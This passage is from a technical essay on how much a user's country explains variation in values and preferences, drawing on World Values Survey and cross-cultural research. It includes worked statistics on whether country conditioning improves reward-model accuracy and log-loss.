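To group the questions, they first followed the survey's own thematic sections. They then recruited 20 university graduates from English-speaking countries to sort the questions into seven domains, and kept only questions on which at least 60% of these judges agreed. Among the domains the judges produced, the between-country shares included:

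| Domain | Between-country share |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Sexuality | 31% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is large. If country averages are normally distributed, and two countries are one standard deviation above and below the centre, about 91% of people in the higher country would score above the lower country's average on a typical question about sexuality, compared with about 74% on one about science and technology. Two people from the same country would fall on the same side of an evenly divided question 60% of the time for sexuality and 53% for science and technology.

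Even for sexuality, most of the variation is among people in the same country. Country explained no more than 50% of the variation in any of Palikot and colleagues' calculations.

The results were similar when questions were grouped by the survey's own sections. The share explained by country averaged less than 10% for economic values, views on science and technology, membership of organisations and the qualities people want in children. It was 11% for trust, and above 15% for religious values, social capital and attitudes towards other groups, including whom people would accept as neighbours. Among questions about what is important in life, answers varied very little between countries on family but a great deal on religion.

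The low result for children's qualities is an average across all the qualities on the list, including some, such as good manners, that are popular in many places. An average for a topic can therefore obscure individual questions on which countries differ sharply, such as obedience, where Japan and Nigeria are far apart. Palikot and colleagues found wide variation within some of their domains, and warn that a few unusual questions distorted the averages for migration and corruption.

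The question format might also lower the share for children's qualities, since country explains less of the variation in yes-or-no answers than in the values behind them. But the questions about neighbours are also yes-or-no, and their shares were high, so format cannot explain the whole difference between topics.

#### How stable the ranking is

Palikot and colleagues repeated the analysis with respondents grouped by cultural zone (seven), region (791), and town or village (3,524) instead of by country. The ranking of questions barely changed, with correlations above 0.92. Results from a second statistical method, within-and-between analysis, had a correlation of 0.98 with the ICCs.

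These checks are weaker than they sound. Towns lie inside regions and regions inside countries, so a question that divides countries will almost always divide their towns as well. The second method compares the same two quantities as the ICC, the variation between groups and the variation inside them, but expresses them as a ratio, so it could hardly have produced a different ranking. By its usual cut-offs, individual differences dominate when the between-country share is below about 25%, country dominates when it is above 75%, and both matter in between. Religion and sexuality, at 26% and 31%, only just reach the middle range.

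Changing the set of countries made much more difference. Palikot and colleagues added data from the European Values Study, which brought the total to 88 countries and 147,260 people but left only 139 comparable variables. The correlation with the original results was 0.60, so some questions must have divided one set of countries much more than the other. The researchers preferred the smaller dataset because the larger one contains so many Western countries. But the larger dataset might be the better guide for a company whose users are mostly in Europe, and a calculation based on its users' countries would be better still.

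Other studies also find that country explains a relatively large share of the variation in religiosity. Palikot and colleagues cite between-country shares of about 25% to 40% for religiosity and related attitudes. Some of the highest shares come from surveys of mostly students, including one of more than 8,000 people in 30 countries. Students in different countries may be more alike than the general populations of those countries, which makes the large religious differences between them notable.

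The choice of questions is another source of uncertainty. Social scientists often choose topics on which they expect countries to differ, and the WVS reflects their interests, so an average over all its questions is not an average over everything that people value. The shares for separate topics have the same weakness to a lesser degree. If the WVS had included more questions about whether people want a loving relationship and fewer about which sexual behaviour they can justify, the share for sexuality would probably have been lower.

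#### Why some topics vary more

Palikot and colleagues suggest three explanations, all devised after seeing the results. One is that older parts of human life may have had more time to diverge, which would explain why countries differ more over religion than over science. But people have raised children for longer than they have had organised religion, and countries differ little in the qualities people want in children.

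They also propose that views on a topic vary more when more factors shape them. Geography, disease and farming may all have shaped religion, for instance, while views on science depend mainly on money and social networks. They acknowledge that this does not explain the large differences in perceptions of corruption.

Finally, they suggest that evolution leaves more freedom in some areas than in others. Every child needs care to survive, so people everywhere value the family, but many different rules about sex and marriage can work. This fits the results for family and sexuality, although such explanations are easy to construct once the results are known. Without a theory that predicts the results, a developer cannot safely guess the share explained by country for a topic that no survey has covered, such as how blunt a chatbot should be.

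### The estimates side by side

| Study | Units | Domain | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede | Individual IBM employees | Work values | 4.2% |
| Gerhart and Fang, reanalysing Hofstede | Individual IBM employees | Work values | 1–7% |
| Steel and Taras | Results of 508 studies | Hofstede's dimensions | 10–30% |
| Taras and colleagues | Sample averages from 558 studies | Hofstede's dimensions | 16–21% |
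| Gerhart, on GLOBE | Averages of 951 organisations | Workplace practices | 23% |
| Desmet and colleagues | Individuals in 76 countries | WVS questions on many topics | 7.4% (F_ST) |
| Fischer and Schwartz | Individuals | Being devout | About 25% |
| Palikot and colleagues | Individuals in 59 countries | Science and technology | 9% |
| | | Economy | 13% |
| | | Corruption; migration | 17% each |
| | | Religion | 26% |
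| | | Sexuality | 31% |

Researchers also disagree about which of these numbers to call large. Gerhart follows the statistician Jacob Cohen, who called 1% of the variance a small effect, 9% medium and 25% large. Palikot and colleagues call anything above 15% high and anything from 5% to 10% small. The result for science and technology is therefore medium by Cohen's standard and small by Palikot's.

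The rows based on individual answers are the most relevant to predicting what individuals prefer, and they support the claim that most variation in values lies within countries. But how much country matters depends on the topic. The share explained by country is more than three times as large for sexuality as for science and technology, in the same survey and among the same people. A country input could therefore help a reward model score answers about sex before marriage but add very little when the prompt is about the benefits of new technology.

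## Whether a small country share makes national culture meaningless

People in the same country disagree so much about values that differences between countries account for only a small share of the total variation. Several researchers who developed the standard measures of national culture argue that it still makes sense to talk about Brazilian or Japanese values. Some of them say that error in survey answers hides much of the difference between countries. They also argue that variation among individuals is the wrong thing to look at.

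### The case for nations as cultural units

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, argue that culture is by definition a property of groups, so disagreement among individuals is not evidence against it. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that pulls people who grow up there towards its central tendency. Smaller groups, they say, are also pulled in other directions but stay within the nation's orbit.

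In World Values Survey (WVS) data, individuals' values form concentric circles around their national average. The averages of towns and regions differ mainly by country, and groups from five large countries cluster by country. Ethnic, linguistic, religious and socio-demographic categories explain almost no variation beyond what country explains.

The circles are weak evidence of a pull, because they appear in any group where most people are near the average and fewer are far from it. People born on a Tuesday would form circles too, with the same centre as everyone else. For nations, the distance between the centres relative to the width of the circles is what matters, and the between-country share measures this.

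Shalom Schwartz offers a different defence. Smith and Bond (2019) explain in *Cultures and Persons* that he responded to the low between-country shares he and Fischer had found by separating a society's culture from its members' values. In this theory, culture is a hidden structure that researchers can only infer from its manifestations, such as common beliefs, practices and symbols, and members' average values.

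Schwartz describes cultures by how they handle three problems that every society faces. The first is how closely to bind individuals to their groups, ranging from autonomy to embeddedness. The second is how to get people to behave responsibly, either as equals or through a hierarchy. The third is whether to fit in with the natural and social environment or try to master it.

If culture lies partly in laws, schools and languages, it can exist without much agreement about values. Smith and Bond mention research showing that languages in individualistic nations more often require speakers to use the pronoun "I". Everyone who speaks such a language uses the pronoun, including people who care more about family than independence.

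Under this theory, a small between-country share is harmless, but the theory is also harder to test, because a lack of shared values no longer counts against it. The best evidence for it is that country scores predict other facts about countries. Smith and Bond cite a meta-analysis that found 87 significant country-level effects for individualism, with an average size of 0.46. If that average excludes nonsignificant effects, it overstates the typical effect.

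Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, divide the research into two fields. Cross-cultural psychology studies how culture shapes individual minds, while what they call comparative culturology studies differences between societies. In comparative culturology, a dimension such as individualism is a set of characteristics that tend to occur together across countries. They need not occur together in any one person's mind, so a method that validates a measure of societies may not validate a measure of individuals.

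### What averaging removes

Akaliyski and colleagues rely on what they call the "miracle of aggregation": when a researcher averages many answers, random errors largely cancel out.

Suppose the variance of answers to one question is 10. Differences between countries contribute 1, lasting differences among compatriots contribute 4, and random error, such as misreadings and hasty choices, contributes 5. The observed between-country share is 1/10, or 10%. With 1,200 respondents per country, the error adds only 5/1,200, or about 0.004, to the variance of the country averages. But it makes up half of the total variance among individuals. Without it, the share would be 1/5, or 20%. In general,

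true share = observed share / reliability,

where reliability is the fraction of the variance in individual answers that is not random error, in this case 0.5.

The correction can be large enough to matter for the argument against country conditioning. Applied to some of the shares that Palikot and colleagues found in the WVS, it gives:

| Domain | Observed share | If 20% of the variance is error | If 50% of the variance is error |
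|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% | 11% | 18% |
| Migration | 17% | 21% | 34% |
| Religion | 26% | 33% | 52% |
| Sexuality | 31% | 39% | 62% |

In the last column, country accounts for more than half of the lasting variation in views on religion and sexuality. The premise that most variation lies within countries would then be false for those topics. However, people probably answer questions about religion more consistently than most other questions, so assuming half is error may be too much. Consistency is usually measured by asking the same people the same questions twice, but the WVS draws a new sample in each wave, so it provides little direct evidence.

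Averaging also removes sincere disagreement. Suppose differences between countries again contribute 1 to a total variance of 10, differences between regions of the same country contribute 0.2, and differences among people in the same region contribute 8.8. If a researcher averages 100 respondents in each region, that last component shrinks to 0.088. Country then accounts for 1/(1 + 0.2 + 0.088), or 78%, of the variance among regional averages, compared with 10% among individuals.

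The result is 78% whether the 8.8 is all error or all firmly held opinion. Akaliyski and colleagues' finding that nations capture most of the variation among towns and regions therefore doesn't show how much individual variation is error. They describe averaging as a way to eliminate random noise and "arbitrary variation" among individuals. Someone's unusual opinion may be arbitrary to a researcher comparing societies, but it is the preference a chatbot is supposed to serve when answering that person.

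### Errors that averaging leaves in

Errors that people in one country share do not cancel out in the country's average. Some make countries look more different than they are, and others hide real differences.

| Problem | Usual effect on the measured between-country share |
|---|---|
| Random error in individual answers | Lowers it |
| Response styles that differ among compatriots | Lowers it |
| Response styles that differ between countries | Raises it |
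| Translations that shift a whole country's answers | Raises it |
| People judging themselves against their compatriots | Lowers it |
| A question that measures different things in different countries | Could do either |

These are only the usual effects. A translation that happens to push two countries' answers closer together, for instance, would lower the share.

A response style is a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of the question, such as agreeing with most statements or choosing the ends of a scale. Suppose 70% of people in each of two countries agree with a statement and 30% disagree. On a five-point scale, people in one country choose 5 or 1, while people in the other choose 4 or 2. The averages are 3.8 and 3.4, and country appears to explain about 2% of the variance, even though the same share of people agree in both countries.

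Researchers often adjust for these habits by subtracting each person's average rating across all values from each of their ratings. This corrects for people who call everything important. But *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) acknowledges that other researchers have shown a person's average rating is itself meaningful. The adjustment can therefore remove real differences along with the habit.

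Translation causes a similar problem. If the word for "obedience" sounds harsher in one language than in others, fewer speakers of that language may choose it. In a country where interviewers use several languages, such translation differences add to the variation within the country.

Correcting for only one kind of error can make an estimate worse. In the earlier example, with an observed share of 10%, suppose half of the variance between countries came from translation. Removing only the random error gives a share of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Removing the translation effect as well gives 0.5/(0.5 + 4), or 11%, so the uncorrected 10% was closer to the truth than the partly corrected 20%.

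#### Judging oneself against compatriots

People tend to judge themselves against those around them. Fischer and Schwartz ruled this out as an explanation for their own results, but it could make the between-country share far too small in other studies. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the reference-group effect. Experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but self-ratings did not show the difference. When Heine and colleagues changed whom participants compared themselves with, the expected differences grew. In another study, people from different cultural backgrounds differed more if they lived in the same country than if they lived in different ones. This makes sense if people in the same country share a standard of comparison.

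Suppose the true country share of variance is 20%, with a variance of 1 between countries and 4 within them, and no random error. If people's answers leave out half of the distance between their country's average and the world average, the measured gaps between countries halve and the variance between them falls to 0.25. The measured share is then 0.25/4.25, or about 6%.

How often this happens is uncertain. *What’s wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* describes the effect as widely discussed but under-examined. *Effects of Reference Group Instructions on Big Five Trait Scores* (2023) tested how much the comparison group matters. Participants rated their agreeableness at 6.77 on average without instructions and 6.28 when told to compare themselves with people in general, a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations. The average was almost the same when they compared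 themselves with people of their own age (6.29) or gender (6.28). Comparing themselves with Japanese people instead of Brazilians might change their ratings more.

Researchers can detect different standards by having everyone rate the same imaginary people. *The effect of response style on self-reported conscientiousness across 20 countries* (2012) used descriptions of such people, called anchoring vignettes, because national averages in self-reports often disagree with more objective evidence. If people in one country rate an imaginary worker as more conscientious than people elsewhere do, they probably have a lower standard for calling someone conscientious.

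The problem should be smaller for questions that do not invite comparison, such as how often someone attends religious services. This may be one reason country explains more of the variation in religion than in general values, though differences in the values themselves could also explain it.

#### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance means that a question measures the same thing in the same way everywhere. A simple model of an answer is

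answer = a + b × (the person's value) + error.

If b differs between countries, answers to the question track the value more closely in some countries than in others. If a differs, two people with the same value give different answers because of where they live, which makes country averages misleading. Statisticians test for both by checking whether the answers to a set of related questions follow the same pattern in every country.

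Large international surveys often fail these tests. *Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) argues that the failures come mainly from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends, and are weak evidence about how people understand the questions. For example, if half of a country's population says yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, the correlation between the answers can be as high as 1. In another country, where 5% say yes to one question and 30% to the other, the correlation cannot exceed 0.35, even if everyone who says yes to the less common question also says yes to the more common one. A test might then report that the questions mean different things in the two countries, when only the percentages differ.

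Welzel and colleagues also found that these failures did not affect how their measures related to other variables. They prefer to judge a measure by those relationships, much as Smith and Bond defend country scores by what the scores predict.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that statisticians already have methods for scales with a few ordered answers. They add that a correlation with an outside variable is informative only if the scores are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection in the title of their reply, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*.

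That objection also applies to the average effect of 0.46, if it is read as a correlation. If half of the variance in country scores were bias unrelated to the outcome, a true correlation of 0.65 would shrink to 0.46, which would still look like good evidence for the scores. Successful predictions show that the scores contain real information, but not how much of the difference between two countries is real.

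In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert defend the original argument and offer a mathematical proof that differences between group averages on such scales produce non-invariance. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) treats invariance as valuable but not necessary for every comparison between countries.

Developers have more reason to worry about invariance than researchers who compare societies. *The mismeasure of culture* (2025) traces the requirement to concerns about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals, and argues that it is unnecessary for cultural measures that predict well at the level of groups. But using a country's survey results in a reward model to score answers for one user involves a judgement about an individual, so the original concern applies.

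### Whether groups inside countries follow national lines

To test whether groups from the same country have similar values, researchers can cluster groups by their average survey answers, without using their country, and check whether those from the same country end up together. Minkov and Hofstede did this in 2012 with World Values Survey averages for 299 regions in 28 countries. In sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial powers drew many of the borders, 58 of 64 regions (91%) clustered with others from their own country.

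*National Culture and Africa Revisited* (van Pinxteren, 2019) points out that regional averages can hide deep divisions. If a country has two ethnic groups with average scores of 8 and 2, and each makes up half of every region, every region averages 5. The regions will look alike however much the two groups disagree.

Van Pinxteren therefore sorted ethnic and language groups instead, using the Afrobarometer survey. In 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 of 187 groups, or 67%, clustered with others from their own country. All 12 groups in Liberia fell into one cluster, as did all nine in Botswana, but Uganda's 14 groups were spread over nine clusters and Zambia's four were each in a different one. In the five countries that both studies covered, 87% of regions clustered by country, compared with 63% of ethnic and language groups.

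Some of that drop may have nothing to do with values. Van Pinxteren included groups with as few as 50 respondents, and small samples give less precise averages, which would scatter some groups by chance. Most Afrobarometer questions are also about government, including how well the president is doing. In Kenya, the Kikuyu formed their own cluster while Uhuru Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, was president, so their answers may reflect support for him as much as a distinct culture. Even so, the results suggest that nations shape some African populations much more than others.

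Regions within a country can also pass such tests. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* analysed 18,768 respondents in 60 regions of Russia and found that the regional averages form a dimension of individualism much like the one that separates countries, so by the study's criteria regions are meaningful cultural units.

Older WVS data also seem to contradict the finding that ethnic group explains almost no differences in values beyond those explained by country. *Measuring Political Culture in Multi-Ethnic Societies* (2000) compared majorities and minorities in 16 countries on ten democratic values, using surveys from 1990 to 1993. Of 259 comparisons, 134 were statistically significant, while chance alone would have produced about 15. The differences between ethnic groups were often far larger than those between countries.

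Both findings could be correct, because a small minority, like the 5% minority in the earlier example, can hold very different views and still add little to the explained variance.

### What a country average represents

Witte and colleagues criticise the use of country averages because an average describes an imaginary person, who is then taken to embody the culture. They note that psychologists check whether the items on a scale agree with one another before averaging them, but rarely check whether the people in a country agree before averaging their scores.

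Their alternative is to count how many people hold each kind of outlook. They define ten ideal rankings of Schwartz's basic values. For example, someone who puts excitement first should rank pleasure and independence next, and tradition, conformity and security last. They match each respondent in the European Social Survey to the closest ranking if the correlation is at least 0.5, and leave the rest unclassified. They then treat a country's culture as the mix of these rankings among its people.

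Blaydes and Grimmer, in *Political cultures*, likewise model each country as a mixture of subcultures that exist across the world. In their model, a Brazilian and a Japanese user could belong to the same subculture, and the two countries would differ in the share of people who belong to it. They also find that some countries have much more consensus than others.

A researcher can still calculate an average for a divided country and use it to predict something else, since neither the arithmetic nor Schwartz's theory requires people to agree. But the average may not describe a typical person. If half of a country's users want blunt advice and half want gentle advice, an answer between the two might satisfy very few of them.

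A country's norms may affect how well an average describes its people. *An overview of Hofstede-inspired country-level culture research in international business since 2006* (Beugelsdijk, Kostova and Roth, 2017) reports a correlation of −0.58 between the spread of values within countries and their "tightness", meaning how strict their norms are and how little deviance people tolerate. People in tighter countries tend to disagree less, so a country input may work better in some countries than in others, even on the same topic. The researchers describe the comparison as an illustration that needs more rigorous work.

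### Comparing societies and predicting one person's preference

The small between-country share does not make national culture meaningless as a description of societies. Country averages are stable enough to compare, and they predict other national characteristics. Random error also makes individuals look more divided than they are. However, problems with translation and measurement invariance leave the exact size of many differences between countries in doubt.

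Compatriots do not necessarily share the same values. Smith and Bond (Bond also co-wrote the "nationology" paper) say that country scores do not enable predictions about individuals within a sample. One reason is that everyone in a country has the same score. A country input can lead a reward model to make different guesses for a Japanese user and a Brazilian user, but it cannot help the model distinguish between two Japanese users who want different answers.

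A reward model with a country input has to predict individual preferences. It scores a particular answer for a particular user, so that user's differences from others in their country do not cancel out as they would in a national average.

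## How much knowing a person's country improves a prediction of their preference

A user's country may be a useful input to a preference model even if only 10% of the variation is between countries. A developer needs to know how much more often the model would predict the user's preference correctly with country as an input than without it. That depends on the between-country share, on whether majorities in different countries want different things, and on how many raters each country has.

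### From a share of variance to correct guesses

Suppose a value such as respect for tradition is normally distributed across the world, and a developer has to guess whether a user is above or below the world median. With no information about the user, the guess is right half the time. If the developer knows the average in the user's country, the best guess is that the user is on the same side of the median as that average.

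How often this works depends on the correlation between people's values and their countries' averages. The covariance of the two equals the variance of the country averages, because people's distances from their own country's average cancel out. Dividing by both standard deviations gives

correlation = standard deviation of country averages / standard deviation of everyone = √share.

A share of 10% therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. Sheppard's theorem, which gave the chance that two compatriots agree, now gives the accuracy of a guess from country alone:

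P(correct guess) = 1/2 + arcsin(√share) / π.

A university statistics handout, *Some hints for Problem 4, Assignment 4*, derives the theorem with polar coordinates, which make it easier to picture. Each person is a point on a graph, with the country's average on one axis and the person's distance from that average on the other, both scaled to the same spread. The points form a round cloud, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. The guess is right for points in two opposite wedges, which together cover 180° plus twice the arcsine in the theorem. For a share of 10%, the arcsine is 18.4°, so the guess is right across 217° of the 360°, or 60% of the time.

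| Between-country share | Correct guesses from country alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 57% |
| 0.10 | 60% |
| 0.20 | 65% |
| 0.30 | 68% |
| 0.50 | 75% |

Because of the square root, even a small share noticeably improves predictions. A share of 10% gives ten more correct guesses per hundred, although two compatriots agree only about three more times per hundred than two strangers do.

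*The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (Wuensch, 2015) applies the same formula to the heights of fathers and sons, which had a correlation of 0.40 in data from 1896. If a man is taller than average, his son has a 63% chance of being taller than average too. Country is equally informative about a value when differences between countries account for 16% of the variance in that value.

The formula assumes that country averages and individual values within each country are normally distributed, that values vary equally within every country, and that the developer knows each country's average exactly. It also requires the between-country share of variance in the underlying value, which is higher than the F_ST for yes-or-no answers.

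The accuracy is an average over all countries. With a share of 10%, guesses are right only half the time for people in a country at the centre of the range, 63% of the time in a country one standard deviation from the centre, and 75% of the time in a country two standard deviations away.

The most important assumption is that people worldwide are split evenly between the two answers. If most people everywhere agree, knowing a person's country adds little, because a developer can already guess well without it. The next table keeps the share at 10% and varies the proportion of people worldwide who prefer answer A to answer B.

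| People worldwide who prefer A | Correct guesses without country | Correct guesses with country |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 63% |
| 70% | 70% | 70.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |

When 80% of people worldwide prefer A, almost nobody lives in a country where most people prefer B, so the developer would guess A for nearly every user whether or not they knew the user's country.

### When national majorities disagree

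Knowing a person's country can also fail to improve accuracy when there are just two countries. Suppose R and S have equal numbers of users, and 60% of people in R and 80% in S prefer A. Without knowing the country, the best guess is always A, which is right for 70% of users. With the country, the best guess is still A in both, so accuracy stays at 70%.

Now suppose only 40% of people in R prefer A, while S stays at 80%. Always guessing A is right 60% of the time. A developer who knows each person's country can guess B in R and A in S, which is right for 60% of people in R and 80% in S, or 70% overall. Using country makes the guess wrong for the 40% of people in R who prefer A, but right for the 60% who prefer B.

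In general, country improves accuracy only through countries whose majority disagrees with the overall majority. Each such country adds

(its share of users) × |2p − 1|,

where p is the fraction of its people who prefer A. In the second example R has half the users and p is 0.4, so the gain is 0.5 × 0.2, or ten percentage points. If R were split 49 to 51, the gain would be only one point.

The between-country share can therefore be a misleading guide to how much knowing someone's country improves accuracy. If 60% of people in one country and 80% in the other prefer A, the share is 4.8%, but knowing the country does not improve accuracy. If the figures are 40% and 60%, the share is lower, at 4%, but knowing the country raises accuracy from 50% to 60%.

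Researchers who study personalised advertising and medicine have faced the same problem. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) illustrates it with two imaginary experiments in which a company sends each customer one of two text messages and records what they spend. In both experiments, message B's advantage over message A shrinks as customers' incomes rise, and it shrinks at the same rate. In the first, B's average lead is small (26.5 against 24.5), so A works better for customers with high incomes, and choosing the message by income raises average spending to 26.9. In the second, B leads by 31.5 to 19.5 and works better for almost everyone, so choosing by income gains nothing.

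Shchetkina and Berman also analysed two large trials of messages encouraging people to get a flu vaccination. In one trial, choosing a message for each person did 18% better than sending everyone the best single message, but in the other it did only 4% better. Most of the difference came from the first trial having more relevant information about its participants, which revealed larger differences in how they responded. In both trials, using messages with less correlated effects would have increased the gain most, because people who responded well to one message would have been less likely to respond well to the others.

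If a chatbot writes two answers about premarital sex that differ only in wording, national differences in sexual values will probably have little effect on which one people prefer. Knowing a user's country can improve the prediction only if at least one of the answers suits users in one country better than users in another.

### Log-loss and mutual information

Unlike accuracy, log-loss reflects how confident a prediction is. It is −log P(chosen answer), the quantity that reward models minimise in training, and is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is 0.32 bits if the model gave the chosen answer a probability of 80%, 1 bit if it gave 50%, and 2.32 bits if it gave 20%.

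When a fraction p of people prefer A, the model minimises its average loss by giving A a probability of exactly p. The average loss is then the entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

In the 60% and 80% example, a model that does not use country assigns A a probability of 70% and has an average loss of H(0.7), or 0.881 bits. A model that uses country assigns A a probability of 60% in R and 80% in S, and its average loss is (0.971 + 0.722)/2, or 0.846 bits. Using country reduces the loss by about 0.03 bits but does not change accuracy.

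| Prefer A in R and S | Accuracy without and with country | Log-loss without and with country | Reduction in log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 70% → 70% | 0.881 → 0.846 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 40% and 80% | 60% → 70% | 0.971 → 0.846 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 40% and 60% | 50% → 60% | 1.000 → 0.971 bits | 0.03 bits |

This reduction is the mutual information between country and preference:

I(preference; country) = H(preference) − H(preference given country).

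Mutual information measures how much learning a person's country reduces uncertainty about their preference. It is zero only if the same percentage of people prefer option A in every country. When countries differ only slightly, it is roughly 0.72 bits times the share of variance in the yes-or-no answers that lies between countries. A share of 4.8% gives 0.034 bits, close to the exact figure.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, define the benefit of extra information as the reduction in the lowest achievable average loss. They show that if there are three or more possible outcomes, mutual information is the only measure of this benefit that meets a basic consistency requirement. The result does not apply to a choice between two answers, which has only two outcomes. Mutual information is still the correct measure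 of the benefit under log-loss, as *On Experiments* (2025) derives for any finite number of outcomes, but other measures are equally legitimate.

For two outcomes, A and B, Jiao and colleagues allow any measure based on a symmetric convex curve, which treats A and B alike and never bends downwards. Accuracy is one such measure, and its curve is a V with its lowest point at 50%. If 60% of people prefer A in one country and 80% do in another, both countries lie on the same straight arm of the V, so telling them apart doesn't improve accuracy. The curves for log-loss and between-country variance bend everywhere, so under those measures any difference between countries counts as a gain.

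Which measure matters more depends on how the developer uses the scores. If a chatbot gives whichever of two answers scores higher, users in R and S both get answer A in the 60% and 80% example, with or without country conditioning. But the size of A's lead matters in training, which weighs the reward score against a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Conditioning on country changes that lead from 0.85 points in both countries to 0.41 in R and 1.39 in S, so training would push the chatbot towards A more strongly for users in S.

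A real model may not achieve the full reduction in log-loss. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines usable information as the reduction that a particular family of models can achieve. For example, a reward model that can learn only one adjustment per country, such as a general preference for shorter answers, could not use a disagreement limited to questions about religion.

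### Gains that an average hides

Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy as an average over all the comparisons in a test. Suppose 5% of the comparisons are like the 40% and 80% example, and on the other 95% the majority prefers the same response in every country. Knowing the person's country then raises accuracy by ten points on the 5%, but by only half a point over the whole test.

With a gain that small, a test of 1,000 comparisons could easily show no improvement or even a loss. Of the 1,000, 50 would be divisive, and about 25 of those would come from users in R, where the two models make different predictions. The model with country would be right on about 15 of the 25 and the model without it on about ten, so the expected gain is five comparisons, with a standard error of about five. The developer would need about 4,000 comparisons for the expected gain to reach two standard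 errors. If the developer instead tested 1,000 divisive comparisons, the expected gain would be 100 comparisons, with a standard error of about 22.

The surveys suggest which prompts are most likely to divide countries, since the between-country share ranges from 9% for science and technology to 31% for sexuality. On questions that divide the world evenly, those shares correspond to guessing correctly 60% and 69% of the time. However, few requests to a chatbot are about religion or sexual morality, so an average over ordinary use will mostly reflect requests for help with things like code and emails, where national majorities probably agree about which answer is better.

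Country conditioning could also make the model better at judging answers about religion but worse at judging answers about cooking, which could leave the average unchanged. A developer who looked only at the average might then drop the input entirely, when it would be better to use it only for some prompts.

### The cost of splitting the raters

The calculations so far assume the developer knows exactly how many people in each country prefer each answer. In practice, the developer has to estimate this from raters, and dividing them by country leaves fewer for each estimate. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, point out that personalising can never do worse in theory than choosing one option for everyone, but may in practice, because finding the best option for each group usually takes much more data than finding the best one overall.

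If a developer uses n raters to estimate the percentage of people who choose each of K options, the best method has an expected extra log-loss of about (K − 1)/(2n) in natural-log units, according to *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025). For a choice between two answers, this is about 0.72/n bits.

Suppose there are 40 countries with 12 raters each, roughly the average for most countries in PRISM. In half of them 60% of people prefer A, and in the other half 80% do. A pooled estimate uses all 480 raters, so its extra loss is only 0.0015 bits. By the same rule, separate estimates for each country have an extra loss of about 0.06 bits, which is more than the 0.035 bits saved by knowing the country. The rule is only approximate for such small samples. But if we add one imaginary vote for each answer, so that no estimate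 is 0% or 100%, an exact calculation still gives an extra loss of 0.047 bits.

| Prefer A in each half of the countries | Measure | Pooled estimate, 480 raters | Separate estimates, 12 raters each | Separate estimates, unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | Accuracy | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| | Log-loss | 0.88 bits | 0.89 bits | 0.85 bits |
| 40% and 80% | Accuracy | 60% | 67% | 70% |
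| | Log-loss | 0.97 bits | 0.89 bits | 0.85 bits |

When 60% of people in one country and 80% in the other prefer A, splitting the raters by country reduces accuracy by three percentage points. In the country where 60% prefer A, there is about a 25% chance that most of a sample of 12 will prefer B (counting half of the ties), and the developer would then guess wrongly for most people there. When 40% and 80% prefer A, the difference between the countries is large enough that separate estimates are more accurate despite such errors.

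There is a convenient rule of thumb for the number of raters a country needs. The gain from country is about 0.72 times the share, and the cost is about 0.72 divided by the number of raters, so the two are equal when

raters per country ≈ 1 / share.

Separate estimates for each country need about 20 raters per country if country accounts for 5% of the variation in preferences, and about 100 if it accounts for 1%. With fewer raters, separate estimates make predictions less accurate on average.

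Developers can take a weighted average of a country's separate estimate and the pooled estimate, giving more weight to the country's own result when it has more raters. In the 60% and 80% example with 12 raters, the best weight on a country's own result is about 0.375, which gives an expected squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.010 for the pooled estimate and 0.017 for separate ones. A single reward model that takes country as an input can have a similar benefit, because most of what it learns comes from all countries together. Training a separate model for each country from scratch loses this advantage, though starting each one from a pooled model recovers some of it.

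The rule of thumb applies to a single comparison that many people rate. In PRISM, participants held their own conversations, so a reward model has to learn general patterns from many different prompts. Learning across prompts helps if a national preference, such as a liking for direct answers, affects many of them. But repeated ratings from one person add less information about a country than the same number of ratings from different people. If 12 people each rate 20 comparisons, and ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 240 ratings estimate the national average only about as precisely as 36 independent ratings would.

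Training a large model also involves estimating much more than one percentage per country, so the penalty may be far larger than the rule suggests. Oh and colleagues kept only countries with more than 20 respondents, yet for one of their two starting models, training on a country's own ratings raised average accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

### When country is worth including

Developers should test whether a country input improves predictions for people whose ratings were not used in training. If they hold out only some of each person's comparisons, the model could do well by learning the tastes of the few raters it has seen from each country. Oh and colleagues split PRISM by user, with 85% for training and 15% for testing, but a country just above their cut-off of 20 respondents would have only about three people in the test.

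The result can depend on which people are in the test. Li and Brunskill therefore repeat the split many times and combine the results. Using this method on a trial of treatments for depression, they found no evidence that choosing treatments individually would help. With a single random split, they would have found a significant benefit 8% of the time. In data on a job-training programme, where the researchers had added an artificial benefit, analyses using a single split failed to detect it 11% of the time.

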